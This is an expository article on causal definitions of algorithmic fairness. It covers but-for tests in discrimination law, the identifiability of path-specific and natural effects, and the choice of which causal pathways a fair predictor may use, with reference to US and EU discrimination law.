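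The majority held that an employer breaks the law if the employee's sex is a but-for cause of the dismissal, meaning that the dismissal would not have happened without it. To find such a cause, a court should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The majority imagined a man and a woman who are both attracted to men and are otherwise alike. If the employer fires only the man, his sex is a but-for cause of the dismissal. Six of the nine justices agreed that firing someone for being gay or transgender is therefore discrimination because of sex.

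In a dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that the two employees differ in more than their sex, since the man is gay and the woman is not. He thought the right comparison was with a woman attracted to women. If the employer would fire her too, he argued, it objects to homosexuality and treats men and women alike.

| Employee | Sex | Attracted to | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man who was fired | Man | Men | Gay |
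| The majority's comparison | Woman | Men | Straight |
| Alito's comparison | Woman | Women | Gay |

Each comparison changes two things. A person's sex and the sex they are attracted to together determine whether they are gay, so changing the person's sex must also change at least one of the other two. Because this is true by definition, it is an unusually clear example of the constitutive relations that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe. Which comparison is right depends on what equal treatment of men and women means in law, and a causal graph cannot show that.

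In *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court* (2022), Robin Dembroff and Issa Kohler-Hausmann criticized the Court's reasoning and argued that but-for tests rest on a misunderstanding of what discrimination is and tend to narrow the law's reach. The test is also narrower than the statute. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that the statute prohibits employment practices in which sex was a motivating factor "even though other factors also motivated the practice".

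Changing one thing at a time to compute a counterfactual has the same limitation as a name swap. Suppose a company required a qualification that few women had been able to obtain, and a court considered an applicant who lacked it. If the court changed only her sex in the counterfactual, she would still lack the qualification and the outcome would be the same. American law deals with such requirements separately, under the doctrine of disparate impact.

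## Whether the effects can be known from data

An auditor who has chosen a causal definition of fairness still has to calculate the quantities in it. A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the stated causal assumptions together determine its value. There are three obstacles to identifying the effects of a protected attribute A, and collecting more records of the same kind removes none of them. The data may leave out common causes or whole groups of people. Natural effects combine a person's outcome under one value of A with the value their mediator would take under another, and no one observes that combination. Claims about an individual depend on the exact structural equations, and very different equations can fit the same data.

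### Unmeasured common causes

An invented example shows what an unmeasured common cause can distort. Let X₁ be a student's college grades and X₂ the score on a law school entrance test:

X₁ = −4A + U₁

X₂ = −2A + 0.5X₁ + U₂

Children of wealthier families do better on both, so U₁ and U₂ are correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, U₁ and U₂ have the same variance, and wealth is unrelated to A. Among students with the same A, each extra point of X₁ then comes with an extra half-point of U₂. In a regression of X₂ on A and X₁, that half-point raises the coefficient on X₁ from 0.5 to 1 and changes the coefficient on A from −2 to 0. The analyst would wrongly conclude that A affects the test only through grades.

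The regression still gives the correct total effect. The true equations give −2 + 0.5 × (−4) = −4, and the regression gives 0 + 1 × (−4) = −4. The error would mislead a court that wants to know the direct effect, but it does not matter for counterfactual fairness, which concerns the effect along all paths combined. The regression's residual is U₂ − 0.5U₁, which would be the same whatever the student's A, so a counterfactually fair predictor can use it.

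Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a way to measure how much unfairness a hidden common cause of the features could introduce. They fit a model in which the features' error terms are independent, and train a predictor on those error terms. They then assume the error terms have a correlation p, refit the equations, and use them to generate each person's counterfactual features. They measure counterfactual unfairness as the average squared change in the predictions. Since p can't be estimated from the data, the analyst repeats the calculation for increasing values of p, and experts judge how large a value is plausible.

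On the law school data, with race as the protected attribute, unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then climbed again. A survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service showed a similar pattern. On both datasets, the unfairness stayed below that of ordinary predictors trained with or without race.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by how far their outputs were from the fair predictor's, not by how much those outputs changed when race changed. The method also allows the features to share hidden causes with one another but not with A, and in the linear example, causes shared only among the features created no unfairness. Some of what the researchers measured may therefore come from equations that fit the data imperfectly, which they suspect caused the initial jump.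 A hidden cause associated with A is a more serious problem. If the group with A = 1 were poorer for reasons that A did not cause, the regressions would attribute the effect of poverty to A, and even the estimate of the total effect would be wrong.

### Selection into the data

Fairness datasets usually cover only people who have already been selected in some way, such as law school applicants. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) showed that this selection can invalidate a model's counterfactuals even when the model fits the data well.

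In the earlier college example, applicants' test scores follow X = 70 − 8A + U. Suppose U is −10, 0 or 10, each for a third of the people in both groups, and only people who would score at least 60 apply.

| U | Score with A = 0 | Score with A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 60 | 52 (does not apply) |
| 0 | 70 | 62 |
| 10 | 80 | 72 |
| Average among applicants | 70 | 67 |

Having A = 1 lowers a person's score by 8 points, but the gap among applicants is only 3, because the weakest third of the group with A = 1 never applied. An analyst who sees only the applicants, and assumes that U has the same average in both groups, would estimate that an applicant who scored 62 with A = 1 would have scored 65 with A = 0, when the correct figure is 70. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a disability that halves the time a student can study. A student who does well enough to apply to law school despite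 it is probably exceptional, but the usual models would treat that student like an average applicant without the disability.

The assumption of ignorability fails here. It requires the features people would have under each value of A to be independent of their actual A. Randomization guarantees this in a drug trial. In the law school data, ignorability would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all still have gone to college, taken the test and earned the same grades and scores as the women who applied.

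Most causal fairness models assume that the background factors are independent of the protected attribute A and of one another. Fawkes and colleagues proved that such a model can produce the true counterfactuals only if ignorability holds among the people in the data. Ignorability holds if the data cover the whole population or are a random sample of it. Otherwise, it holds only if the influences on selection into the data cancel exactly.

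Ignorability fails for the Adult census dataset. A woman in the general population was about 0.475 times as likely as a man to be in the data, so under ignorability, any woman's chance of inclusion would have been about 2.1 times as high had she been a man. But the dataset includes everyone in the census data who met certain criteria, such as working more than zero hours. A woman who met them was certain to be included, so her probability of inclusion had she been a man would have to be about 2.1, which is impossible. Chiappa's and Nabi and Shpitser's experiments on this dataset therefore lack a condition that would guarantee that their path-specific effects are identifiable.

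A correct model would have to let the background factors depend on A, but an analyst cannot learn how from the selected data. Fawkes and colleagues proved that a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to one of the usual models, which ignore this dependence, still satisfies demographic parity among the people in the data. They argue that it has no further causal meaning. Their proofs treat sex at birth as randomly assigned, and they do not extend the proofs to race, which is associated with a family's income and neighborhood from birth.

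### Cross-world independence

Even complete records of everyone would not be enough for the natural effects. These also require cross-world independence:

Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a*) for every m

Here ⊥ means "is independent of", and a and a* are different values of A. In the hiring example, where M is qualifications, the independence assumption implies that knowing whether the employer would hire a certain applicant as a qualified woman would not help us predict whether the same applicant would have been qualified as a man.

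The mediation formula uses the assumption in a single step. The goal is the hiring rate for people whom the employer treats as women but who have the qualifications they would have had as men:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_m E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] × P(M(0) = m)

= Σ_m E[Y(1, m)] × P(M(0) = m)

= Σ_m E[Y | A = 1, M = m] × P(M = m | A = 0)

The first line follows from the rules of probability. The second drops the condition M(0) = m, which is valid only under cross-world independence. The third replaces counterfactuals with observed rates, on the ordinary assumption that there are no unmeasured common causes.

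To check the second line, a researcher would have to observe the same people's mediators under one value of A and their outcomes under the other. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, explain that this would take a crossover trial in which the effects of the first treatment have worn off completely before the second begins. Such trials are rarely possible in medicine and are impossible when A is a person's sex.

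A double standard is enough to violate the assumption. Suppose half the men and half the women who apply to the employer have an assertive manner that shows in their cover letters. Schools reward assertiveness in boys, and the employer dislikes it in qualified women.

| | Men qualified | Women qualified | Qualified women hired | Other women hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 90% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
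| Not assertive | 30% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| All | 60% | 40% | 30% | 10% |

The employer does not care whether men are assertive. The bottom row matches the employer's records, so the mediation formula again gives 22 percent as the share of applicants with men's qualifications who would get the job if treated as women. The true figure is 16 percent, the average of 10 percent among assertive applicants (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10) and 22 percent among the rest (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10). Since the employer hires 38 percent of men, the natural direct effect is −22 percentage points rather than the −16 the formula implies.

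An analyst could not detect the mistake from the records. Among men, assertiveness affects qualifications but not hiring, and among women it affects hiring but not qualifications, so there is no confounding within either group. An experiment that set applicants' sex and qualifications would also produce exactly the rates in the bottom row.

Andrews and Didelez built a medical example with the same structure. An undiscovered gene slows the walking of older people who have not had knee surgery. In those who have had the surgery, the gene no longer affects walking but causes scars that lower their quality of life. They simulated 327,680 versions for a continuous and a yes-or-no measure of quality of life. With the yes-or-no measure, the mediation formula was never off by more than about 4 percentage points, but in the worst case the error was almost 70 percent of the effect. With the continuous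 measure, the error reached about three standard deviations of the unexplained variation.

### Pearl against Robins and Richardson

Pearl's structural causal models usually imply cross-world independence. M(0) depends only on U_M and Y(1, m) only on U_Y, so if U_M and U_Y are independent, M(0) and Y(1, m) are too. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, note that reliance on such models has long hidden this assumption from their users. Robins's models are weaker and assume independence only within one world, between Y(a, m) and M(a). With no unmeasured common causes, both kinds of model give the same predictions for any experiment that sets A or M, but only Pearl's determine E[Y(1, M(0))].

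Some statisticians and philosophers object that a theory whose predictions no experiment can refute is not scientific. Robins and Richardson supported the objection with a case in which Pearl's model gets the natural direct effect wrong and no experiment on the variables in the graph could reveal the error. Pearl had answered such critics by describing a real trial that would measure the effect, much like the trial of nicotine-free cigarettes described earlier. Robins and Richardson replied that such a trial depends on splitting the treatment into parts that are not in the original graph, and on what the analyst assumes about those parts. They did not side with the strictest critics, because many experiments on the original variables would also be unethical or impossible.

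In the double standard example, Pearl's position would be that assertiveness belongs in the graph because it is a common cause of qualifications and hiring. Adjusting for it gives the correct 16 percent. But the auditor has to think of assertiveness first, without the usual warning sign, which is an association within the same group between assertiveness and both qualifications and hiring.

### Ways around the assumption

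One alternative is the interventional effect, which assigns qualifications at random, in the proportions found among men, instead of giving each applicant the qualifications they would have had as a man. Since a random draw has no connection with assertiveness, the employer would hire 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 percent of these applicants as women. The mediation formula therefore gives this quantity correctly even when it gets the natural effect wrong. The interventional effect may help a government predict the results of a training program. But because it describes randomly assigned qualifications, it does not show how the employer would have treated a particular person with their own record, which is the question in a lawsuit.

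Another approach splits A into a part that affects only the mediator and a part that affects the outcome by other routes. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this idea into a complete theory that never refers to two worlds at once and makes predictions that future trials can test. In hiring, a researcher could separate applicants' own sex from the sex the employer perceives by sending real men's applications under women's names. If the double standard exists, the employer would hire 16 percent of them, and the auditor would learn that the figure of 22 percent was wrong. This works only if the name changes nothing but the perceived sex, and if sex affects the application only through the mediators the analyst has listed.

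Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, keep the natural effects and ask what else would have to be true for them to fit into one world. Their answer is a susceptibility marker, a trait S that A does not affect. People without it never have M = 1, and people with it always have M = 1 when A = 0. S is then equal to M(0), and

E[Y(1, M(0))] = E[Y(1, 1) | S = 1] × P(S = 1) + E[Y(1, 0) | S = 0] × P(S = 0)

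Each term involves only A = 1. In one example, A is a vaccine, M is infection, Y is a rare heart inflammation that the vaccine or the infection can cause, and S marks the people who would catch the disease if unvaccinated.

The marker also implies that A can prevent M but never cause it. In the hiring example, some childhood trait would have to determine exactly who would be qualified if they were a man, and anyone who would be qualified as a woman would also have to be qualified as a man. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that their conditions are plausible in most settings, but treating M(0) as an ordinary characteristic of a person requires such strong assumptions.

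### Individual counterfactuals and two coin flips

The natural effects are averages, but counterfactual fairness concerns each individual. As the two admission rules for department A at Berkeley showed, data can leave an individual's counterfactual open even when there is no selection and no hidden common cause. Let A and U be independent flips of a fair coin, each 0 or 1, and compare two models:

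Model 1: X = U

Model 2: X = U XOR A

XOR means that X is 1 if exactly one of U and A is 1.

| A | U | X in Model 1 | X in Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, each of the four combinations of A and X occurs a quarter of the time, so observational data cannot distinguish the models. Experiments cannot distinguish them either, because X is still a fair coin if a researcher sets A to 0 or 1, and A is still a fair coin if the researcher sets X.

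The predictor Ŷ = X is counterfactually fair in Model 1, because changing a person's A does not change X. In Model 2, changing A flips X, so every person would have received the opposite prediction. If A is sex and X is the choice to study engineering, then sex has no influence on anyone's choice in Model 1, while in Model 2 everyone would have made the opposite choice had they been the other sex. In both models, half of the men and half of the women study engineering.

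Few people would believe Model 2, but an analyst can rule it out only by assuming something about how A affects people. One such assumption is that A pushes everyone in the same direction. Another, built into Kusner and colleagues' most detailed models, is that A adds the same amount to everyone's X. Either assumption rules out Model 2. Mixtures of effects are harder to dismiss. If being female discouraged a tenth of people from engineering and encouraged another tenth, the overall shares would again be equal, but the predictor would be unfair to a fifth of the population.

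### The recanting witness

The same ambiguity can affect averages along particular paths. Take a simpler version of the earlier example about field of study (M₁) and an employer's test (M₂), in which sex affects the test only through the field:

A → M₁, M₁ → M₂, M₁ → Y, M₂ → Y

Suppose half of men and half of women study engineering. Engineers pass the test 80 percent of the time and others 20 percent, and the employer hires only engineers who pass. It therefore hires 40 percent of each sex. An analyst wants the effect of changing men to women along the path A → M₁ → M₂ → Y alone, which runs from sex to field to test result to hiring. As before, this requires two values of each man's field at once. The test result must depend on M₁(1), the field he would have studied as a woman, while the employer's decision must use M₁(0), the field he studied as a man.

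If sex never affects the choice of field, as in Model 1, nothing changes, so the effect is zero. If it always reverses the choice, as in Model 2, everyone the employer sees as an engineer takes the test as a non-engineer. The employer then hires 0.5 × 20 = 10 percent, and the effect is −30 percentage points. No data on A, M₁, M₂ and Y, observational or experimental, can show which answer is correct.

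Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, called a variable like M₁ a recanting witness because it has to behave as if A had one value along one path and a different value along another. A variable other than A is a recanting witness if a chosen path runs from A through it to the outcome and another path from it to the outcome is not chosen. They proved that, when there are no unmeasured common causes, experiments can determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. The proof that a witness makes the effect unidentifiable uses two models that, like the coin-flip models, predict the same results for every experiment but differ in what they imply for the same individual under two values of A.

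Their main example is the AIDS drug AZT. It can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. The drug, the pneumonia and both treatments affect survival directly, but the headaches do not. An analyst can find out from data what AZT would do if patients took only as many painkillers as they would without AZT. The analyst cannot answer the same question about antibiotics, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics.

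Steen and Vansteelandt show that natural effects also cannot be identified from data when the protected attribute A affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Measuring that common cause does not help. Linear models are an exception, because in them A shifts the common cause by the same amount for everyone.

An analyst can avoid recanting witnesses by separating paths according to the first arrow leaving A. Avin and colleagues showed that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that separates paths this way. Nabi and Shpitser's analysis of the Adult dataset, for example, counts every path that starts with an effect on marital status as unfair. An analyst who wants to count one consequence of marital status as fair and another as unfair has to make assumptions about individuals.

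### Bounds

Data that do not determine an effect may still limit its size. Suppose that the gap between department A's admission rates at Berkeley, 62 percent for men and 82 percent for women, was wholly an effect of sex on the decision. Then at least 20 percent of applicants would have received a different decision as a member of the other sex, because otherwise the rates could not differ by 20 points. The share could be at most 56 percent, if the 38 percent whom the department would reject as men and the 18 percent whom it would reject as women did not overlap. Bounds like these can establish that a decision rule is unfair to some individuals, but they are much less useful for showing that it is fair. For the coin flips, they run from 0 to 100 percent.

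Andrews and Didelez give bounds for the natural direct effect that do not assume cross-world independence. For the employer, E[Y(1, M(0))] can be as high as min(0.6, 0.3) + min(0.4, 0.1) = 0.4. This happens if everyone the employer would hire as a qualified woman would have been qualified as a man, and everyone it would hire as an unqualified woman would have been unqualified as a man. If the reverse is true, it is zero. The natural direct effect could therefore be anywhere from −38 to +2 percentage points, a range that includes zero even though the employer treats the sexes differently. The controlled direct effects, −20 points for qualified applicants and −10 for the rest, do not depend on cross-world independence, so a plaintiff would do better to rely on them.

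*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) extends the idea to any counterfactual measure for variables with a limited number of values. Its algorithm draws thousands of structural causal models that fit the data and a given graph, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results. The paper applies the algorithm to COMPAS risk scores and examines who received a score above 5. The table converts the results into contributions to each gap, in percentage points.

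| Comparison | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American defendants and others | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Defendants over 30 and under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Men and women | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The narrow range for race follows from the graph, so it is less informative than it looks. Rho and colleagues derived the graph from a search algorithm and their own judgment, and it contains no causal path from race to the score. The whole gap between racial groups must therefore be spurious, and the range merely surrounds the observed gap. They conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race. Plečko and Bareinboim assumed that race can affect a defendant's criminal record, so they would not have reached that conclusion from the same dataset.

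The ranges are also narrower than true bounds because they leave out the most extreme 5 percent of the sampled models. How many models fall at the extremes depends on how the algorithm draws them. In the coin-flip example, the result would depend on how often the algorithm drew equations like those of Model 2, even with unlimited data.

### Several models at once

An organization that cannot choose between causal models might try to make its predictor counterfactually fair under all of them. Kilbertus and colleagues credit Russell and colleagues (2017) with a method for doing this with a short list of models. The method protects against a wrong choice as long as the right model is on the list.

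Requiring fairness under several causal models can leave a predictor with no information to use, as it does in the coin-flip example. Under Model 1, the prediction must not change when A changes and X stays the same. Under Model 2, it must not change when A and X both flip. Only predictors that ignore both A and X meet both requirements. Model 2 is far-fetched, but every plausible model added to the list can remove information in the same way, so the organization still has to decide which models to take seriously.

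Nabi and Shpitser argued against altering a graph until the effect becomes identifiable. In the engineering example, deleting the arrow from field to hiring would remove the recanting witness, but the employer would still look at the applicant's field. Without the arrow, the calculated effect would be zero, because men and women pass the test equally often. If sex in fact always reversed the choice of field, that answer would be wrong by 30 points.

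An analyst can more honestly ask instead for the combined effect of sex along both routes through field of study. That effect is identifiable, and it is zero in both versions of the example. This answer will not satisfy someone who objects to only one of the routes.

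## Which pathways a fair predictor may use

Anyone who objects to only one of the routes from A to a decision needs a reason from outside the mathematics. Kilbertus and colleagues let the analyst declare a mediator acceptable, while Nabi and Shpitser, like Chiappa, ask the user to mark the unfair paths. Using counterfactual fairness is also a choice, since it permits no effect of A along any path. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) describe a test that takes a dataset, a predictor and a list of acceptable effects. The list can contain any combination of the direct, indirect and spurious effects, and they call the list in their own example arbitrary.

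Three cases help test the reasons people give for accepting a path. At Berkeley, sex affected which department applicants chose, and the department affected their chance of admission. In criminal justice, race can affect how often the police have arrested a defendant, and prior arrests raise the defendant's risk score. In hiring, women are more likely than men to have taken a career break to raise children, and employers may hold the break against them.

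### Relevance to the decision

The most familiar reason for accepting a path is that the mediator matters for the job. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither had much to do with job performance. The United States Supreme Court ruled against the company, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

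Relevance can also limit how much a mediator should influence a prediction. Suppose 50 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men applying for a job have taken a career break. A break lowers a person's first-year output by 2 points on a 100-point scale, but supervisors rate people who took one 6 points lower. The loss of output justifies an average gap between the sexes of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points. A model trained on the supervisors' ratings would produce a gap of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points.

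A mediator can be relevant to the recorded outcome but not to what the decision-maker cares about. Prior arrests predict later arrests better than they predict later crimes, partly because the police tend to keep patrolling the same neighborhoods. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, describe a similar error in a health tool applied to about 200 million people a year in the United States. The tool used predicted spending on care as a measure of how sick patients were. Black patients faced more barriers to care and so spent less, and they made up 17.7 percent of those the tool selected for extra help. Correcting the error would have raised their share to 46.5 percent.

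Department choice at Berkeley isn't a qualification, but a department can admit only people who apply to it, and it has a limited number of places. Its admissions committee therefore has little alternative but to accept the path through department choice. The university as a whole has more freedom because it can move money and places between fields.

Relevance can't be the only test, because A itself is sometimes relevant. Young women have fewer car accidents than young men, for example, but the European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could not charge men and women different premiums. American employment law allows an employer to require a particular sex, religion or national origin in the rare cases where the job depends on it, but never a particular race.

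### Choice and circumstance

Another view is that people should bear the consequences of their choices but not of circumstances such as their race, their sex or the family they were born into. This view seems to favor allowing the effect of sex that passes through department choice, since applicants chose where to apply, although their sex, which they did not choose, influenced that choice.

In *Equality of Opportunity* (1998), the economist John Roemer proposed separating effort from circumstances by comparing each person's effort with that of other people in the same circumstances. On this measure, a student who works harder than 80 percent of students from poor families has made as much effort as one who works harder than 80 percent of students from rich families, even if the second student puts in more hours. In causal terms, this removes the effect of A on the mediator and keeps the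 differences among people with the same A. Kusner and colleagues' Fair Add predictor similarly compared law students with the average for their own race and sex.

Roemer's version of the argument therefore does not support accepting the path from sex through department choice. Accepting that path requires believing that people remain responsible for choices their sex influenced. This is a reasonable position, since something influences every choice, but it needs a further argument about how much influence is too much.

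Prior arrests depend on both a defendant's choices and policing, which the defendant doesn't control. Suppose 20 percent of the people in each of two groups commit an offense, and the police arrest a quarter of the offenders in one group and half in the other. The arrest rates are 5 and 10 percent, and the difference is entirely due to policing. The rates would also be 5 and 10 percent if the police arrested a quarter of offenders in both groups, but 20 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other committed offenses. Someone who judges a pathway by whether it reflects choice would object to the path through arrests in the first case and might accept it in the second, but data on arrests alone would be identical in both.

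Career breaks also reflect a mix of choice and circumstance. Some people take them because of illness. A couple may choose to have the lower earner stay home, but the woman may be the lower earner because employers underpay women.

### Whether discrimination produced the mediator

A narrower rule would forbid a path only if discrimination caused the difference in the mediator. The moving company in the earlier example followed this rule. It corrected women's years of experience because previous employers had turned women away, but it did not correct for the direct effect of sex on strength.

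At Berkeley, the path through department choice is unacceptable if women avoided certain departments because of their reputation for treating women badly, but acceptable if women simply preferred other subjects. Likewise, a predictor could not use the part of the arrest gap caused by unequal policing. In hiring, the rule would protect a woman whose employer refused to take her back after maternity leave but not one who decided to stay home, and a predictor given only the length of the break cannot distinguish the two cases.

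This rule can also seem too lenient. Women need time to recover from childbirth even if no one has treated them unfairly, and many people would object to an employer who penalized them for taking that time. The rule also needs a time limit, because discrimination against earlier generations still affects where families live and how much they own.

### Whether the decision-maker is responsible

An employer might reply that it should be responsible only for its own actions. Greiner and Rubin's method makes a similar assumption, since it measures only effects that arise after the decision-maker first perceives a person's race. On this view, an employer does not have to make up for a career break it did not cause.

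Which pathways a predictor may fairly use depends on who counts as the decision-maker. A Berkeley admissions committee did not steer women away from mathematics, but the university may have underfunded the fields that attracted them. A company that sells risk scores does not make arrests, but the courts that use the scores and the police who make the arrests are both part of the state. An employer might not be responsible for an applicant's career break, but it would be if she had been its employee and stopped working because it refused her shorter hours.

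An employer that did not cause a disadvantage still decides whether to add to it. If every employer refuses to hire people because of career breaks that another employer caused, those people will stay out of work, although no one accepts responsibility. Kusner and colleagues' answer is that a bank should disregard the effects of other firms' prejudice. This avoids the outcome, but at the bank's expense.

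| Reason for accepting a path | Department choice | Prior arrests | Career breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Yes, for a committee with fixed places | Yes for predicting arrests, doubtful for predicting crime | Only for the actual loss of output |
| Choice | Only if influenced choices count | For offending, not for unequal policing | Depends on why the person stopped work |
| No past discrimination | Depends on why women applied elsewhere | Not for unequal policing | Not if an employer forced the person out |
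| No responsibility | Yes for the committee, doubtful for the university | Yes for a private vendor, doubtful for a court | Yes, unless the same employer caused the break |

These reasons conflict largely because they concern different parts of the path A → M → Y. Relevance concerns the arrow from M to Y, choice and past discrimination concern the arrow from A to M, and responsibility depends on who controls each arrow. A career break can reduce someone's output and also result from discrimination, so an employer that labels the whole path acceptable or unacceptable has to ignore one of these facts.

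### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law partly answers the question of which paths are acceptable. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim match direct effects with disparate treatment, and indirect and spurious effects with disparate impact. To prove disparate treatment, a plaintiff can show that a similarly situated person outside the protected group would have fared better, which resembles changing A while holding the mediators fixed. In a disparate-impact case, the employer can defend a neutral practice as a business necessity.

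In 1991, Congress added a three-step test for disparate impact to Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

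But the match with causal effects fails in several cases. Disparate treatment depends on why the employer acted. An employer that rejects everyone from a certain district to avoid hiring Black people commits disparate treatment, even though race affects its decisions only through the district. Conversely, a direct effect of sex on pay may only reflect career breaks missing from the data, as in the census example.

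Disparate impact concerns a specific practice, whereas an indirect effect combines every practice that responds to the mediators. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), most of a salmon company's cannery workers were nonwhite, and most of its other workers were white. The Supreme Court held that these numbers were not enough to show disparate impact and that the workers who sued had to identify the practice responsible. The law also doesn't require a plaintiff to prove that race caused the difference in a mediator. In *Griggs*, it was enough that fewer Black applicants could meet the company's requirements.

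A list of acceptable paths does not include anything like the third step of the legal test. A written exam may be relevant to a job, but if a practical exercise predicts performance equally well and produces a smaller gap between groups, the employer may have to use the exercise. Whether the path through the exam is acceptable therefore depends on the available alternatives.

The size of a gap also matters in law. Carey and Wu mention the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80 percent of another group's rate is a warning sign. The rule applies to employment, but the Berkeley admissions figures can illustrate it. Women's campus-wide admission rate was 78 percent of men's, just below the threshold. In department A, men's rate was 76 percent of women's. The rule would therefore raise a concern about women if one examined the whole campus, but about men if one examined only department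 A.

### American law in late 2026

Federal agencies have moved away from enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact cases low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for organizations that receive federal funds in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

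The fullest legal argument for the change is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. The Office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they made employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent, and so pushed employers toward decisions based on race. In its view, a disparate impact matters only as evidence of probable intentional discrimination.

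The Office of Legal Counsel accepts a practice as a business necessity if it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. It presumes that background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are job-related. It also requires plaintiffs to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, so that employers are not held responsible for disparities they did not create. This combines a weak test of relevance with a strong version of the argument from responsibility. Nearly every indirect path with a plausible connection to the job would pass, including those through prior arrests and career breaks.

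On October 28, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers should use arrest and conviction records, with immediate effect. Employers may keep any lawful practices they adopted because of that guidance. The agency has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

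But the opinion did not amend Title VII or end private lawsuits or claims under state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). An applicant rejected because of an arrest record can still sue, even if the federal government would not. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's retreat from earlier protections has led to at least two lawsuits (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). A company that builds a predictor on the administration's view of which paths are acceptable therefore still risks losing in court.

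### European law

The European Union uses the term indirect discrimination for something close to disparate impact. Under its Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Other directives apply the same idea to sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment. The claimant need not prove intent. The necessity requirement is stricter than the Office of Legal Counsel's standard, because a convenient rule fails if a less harmful one would serve the same aim.

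A British government inspector named Cadman earned less than male colleagues doing the same work because they had served longer. In a 2006 judgment that bears on career breaks, the Court of Justice held that employers may generally reward length of service without proving its value for each job, since experience usually helps people work better. Under this ruling, the path through experience is acceptable by default, but the employer has to justify rewarding length of service if a worker produces evidence that raises serious doubts about its value in a particular job.

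### Using A to correct for its effects

A predictor that removes the effects of A may need A as an input. The college in the earlier example satisfied counterfactual fairness by adding 8 points to the scores of applicants with A = 1. Supporters of the criterion see this as equal treatment of people with equal background factors, but a court may see it as disparate treatment, since two applicants with the same score can receive different decisions because of their race or sex.

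In employment, the conflict with American law is explicit. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores on the basis of race or sex. Less direct corrections are also risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats any neutral-looking measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. The EEOC has also withdrawn its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*.

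One possible compromise is to use A in training the model but not in making decisions. Tschantz mentions methods based on the idea that this may be acceptable even where classifying people by A is not. Whether it works depends on which paths are acceptable. In the earlier pay example, each year of experience was worth $2,000, and women received $3,000 less than men with the same experience. A regression that includes sex recovers the $2,000. If the path through experience is acceptable, the firm can apply the men's formula to everyone without knowing a new applicant's sex. If the firm also wants to make up for the two years of experience that women lost because of their sex, it needs to know each applicant's sex.

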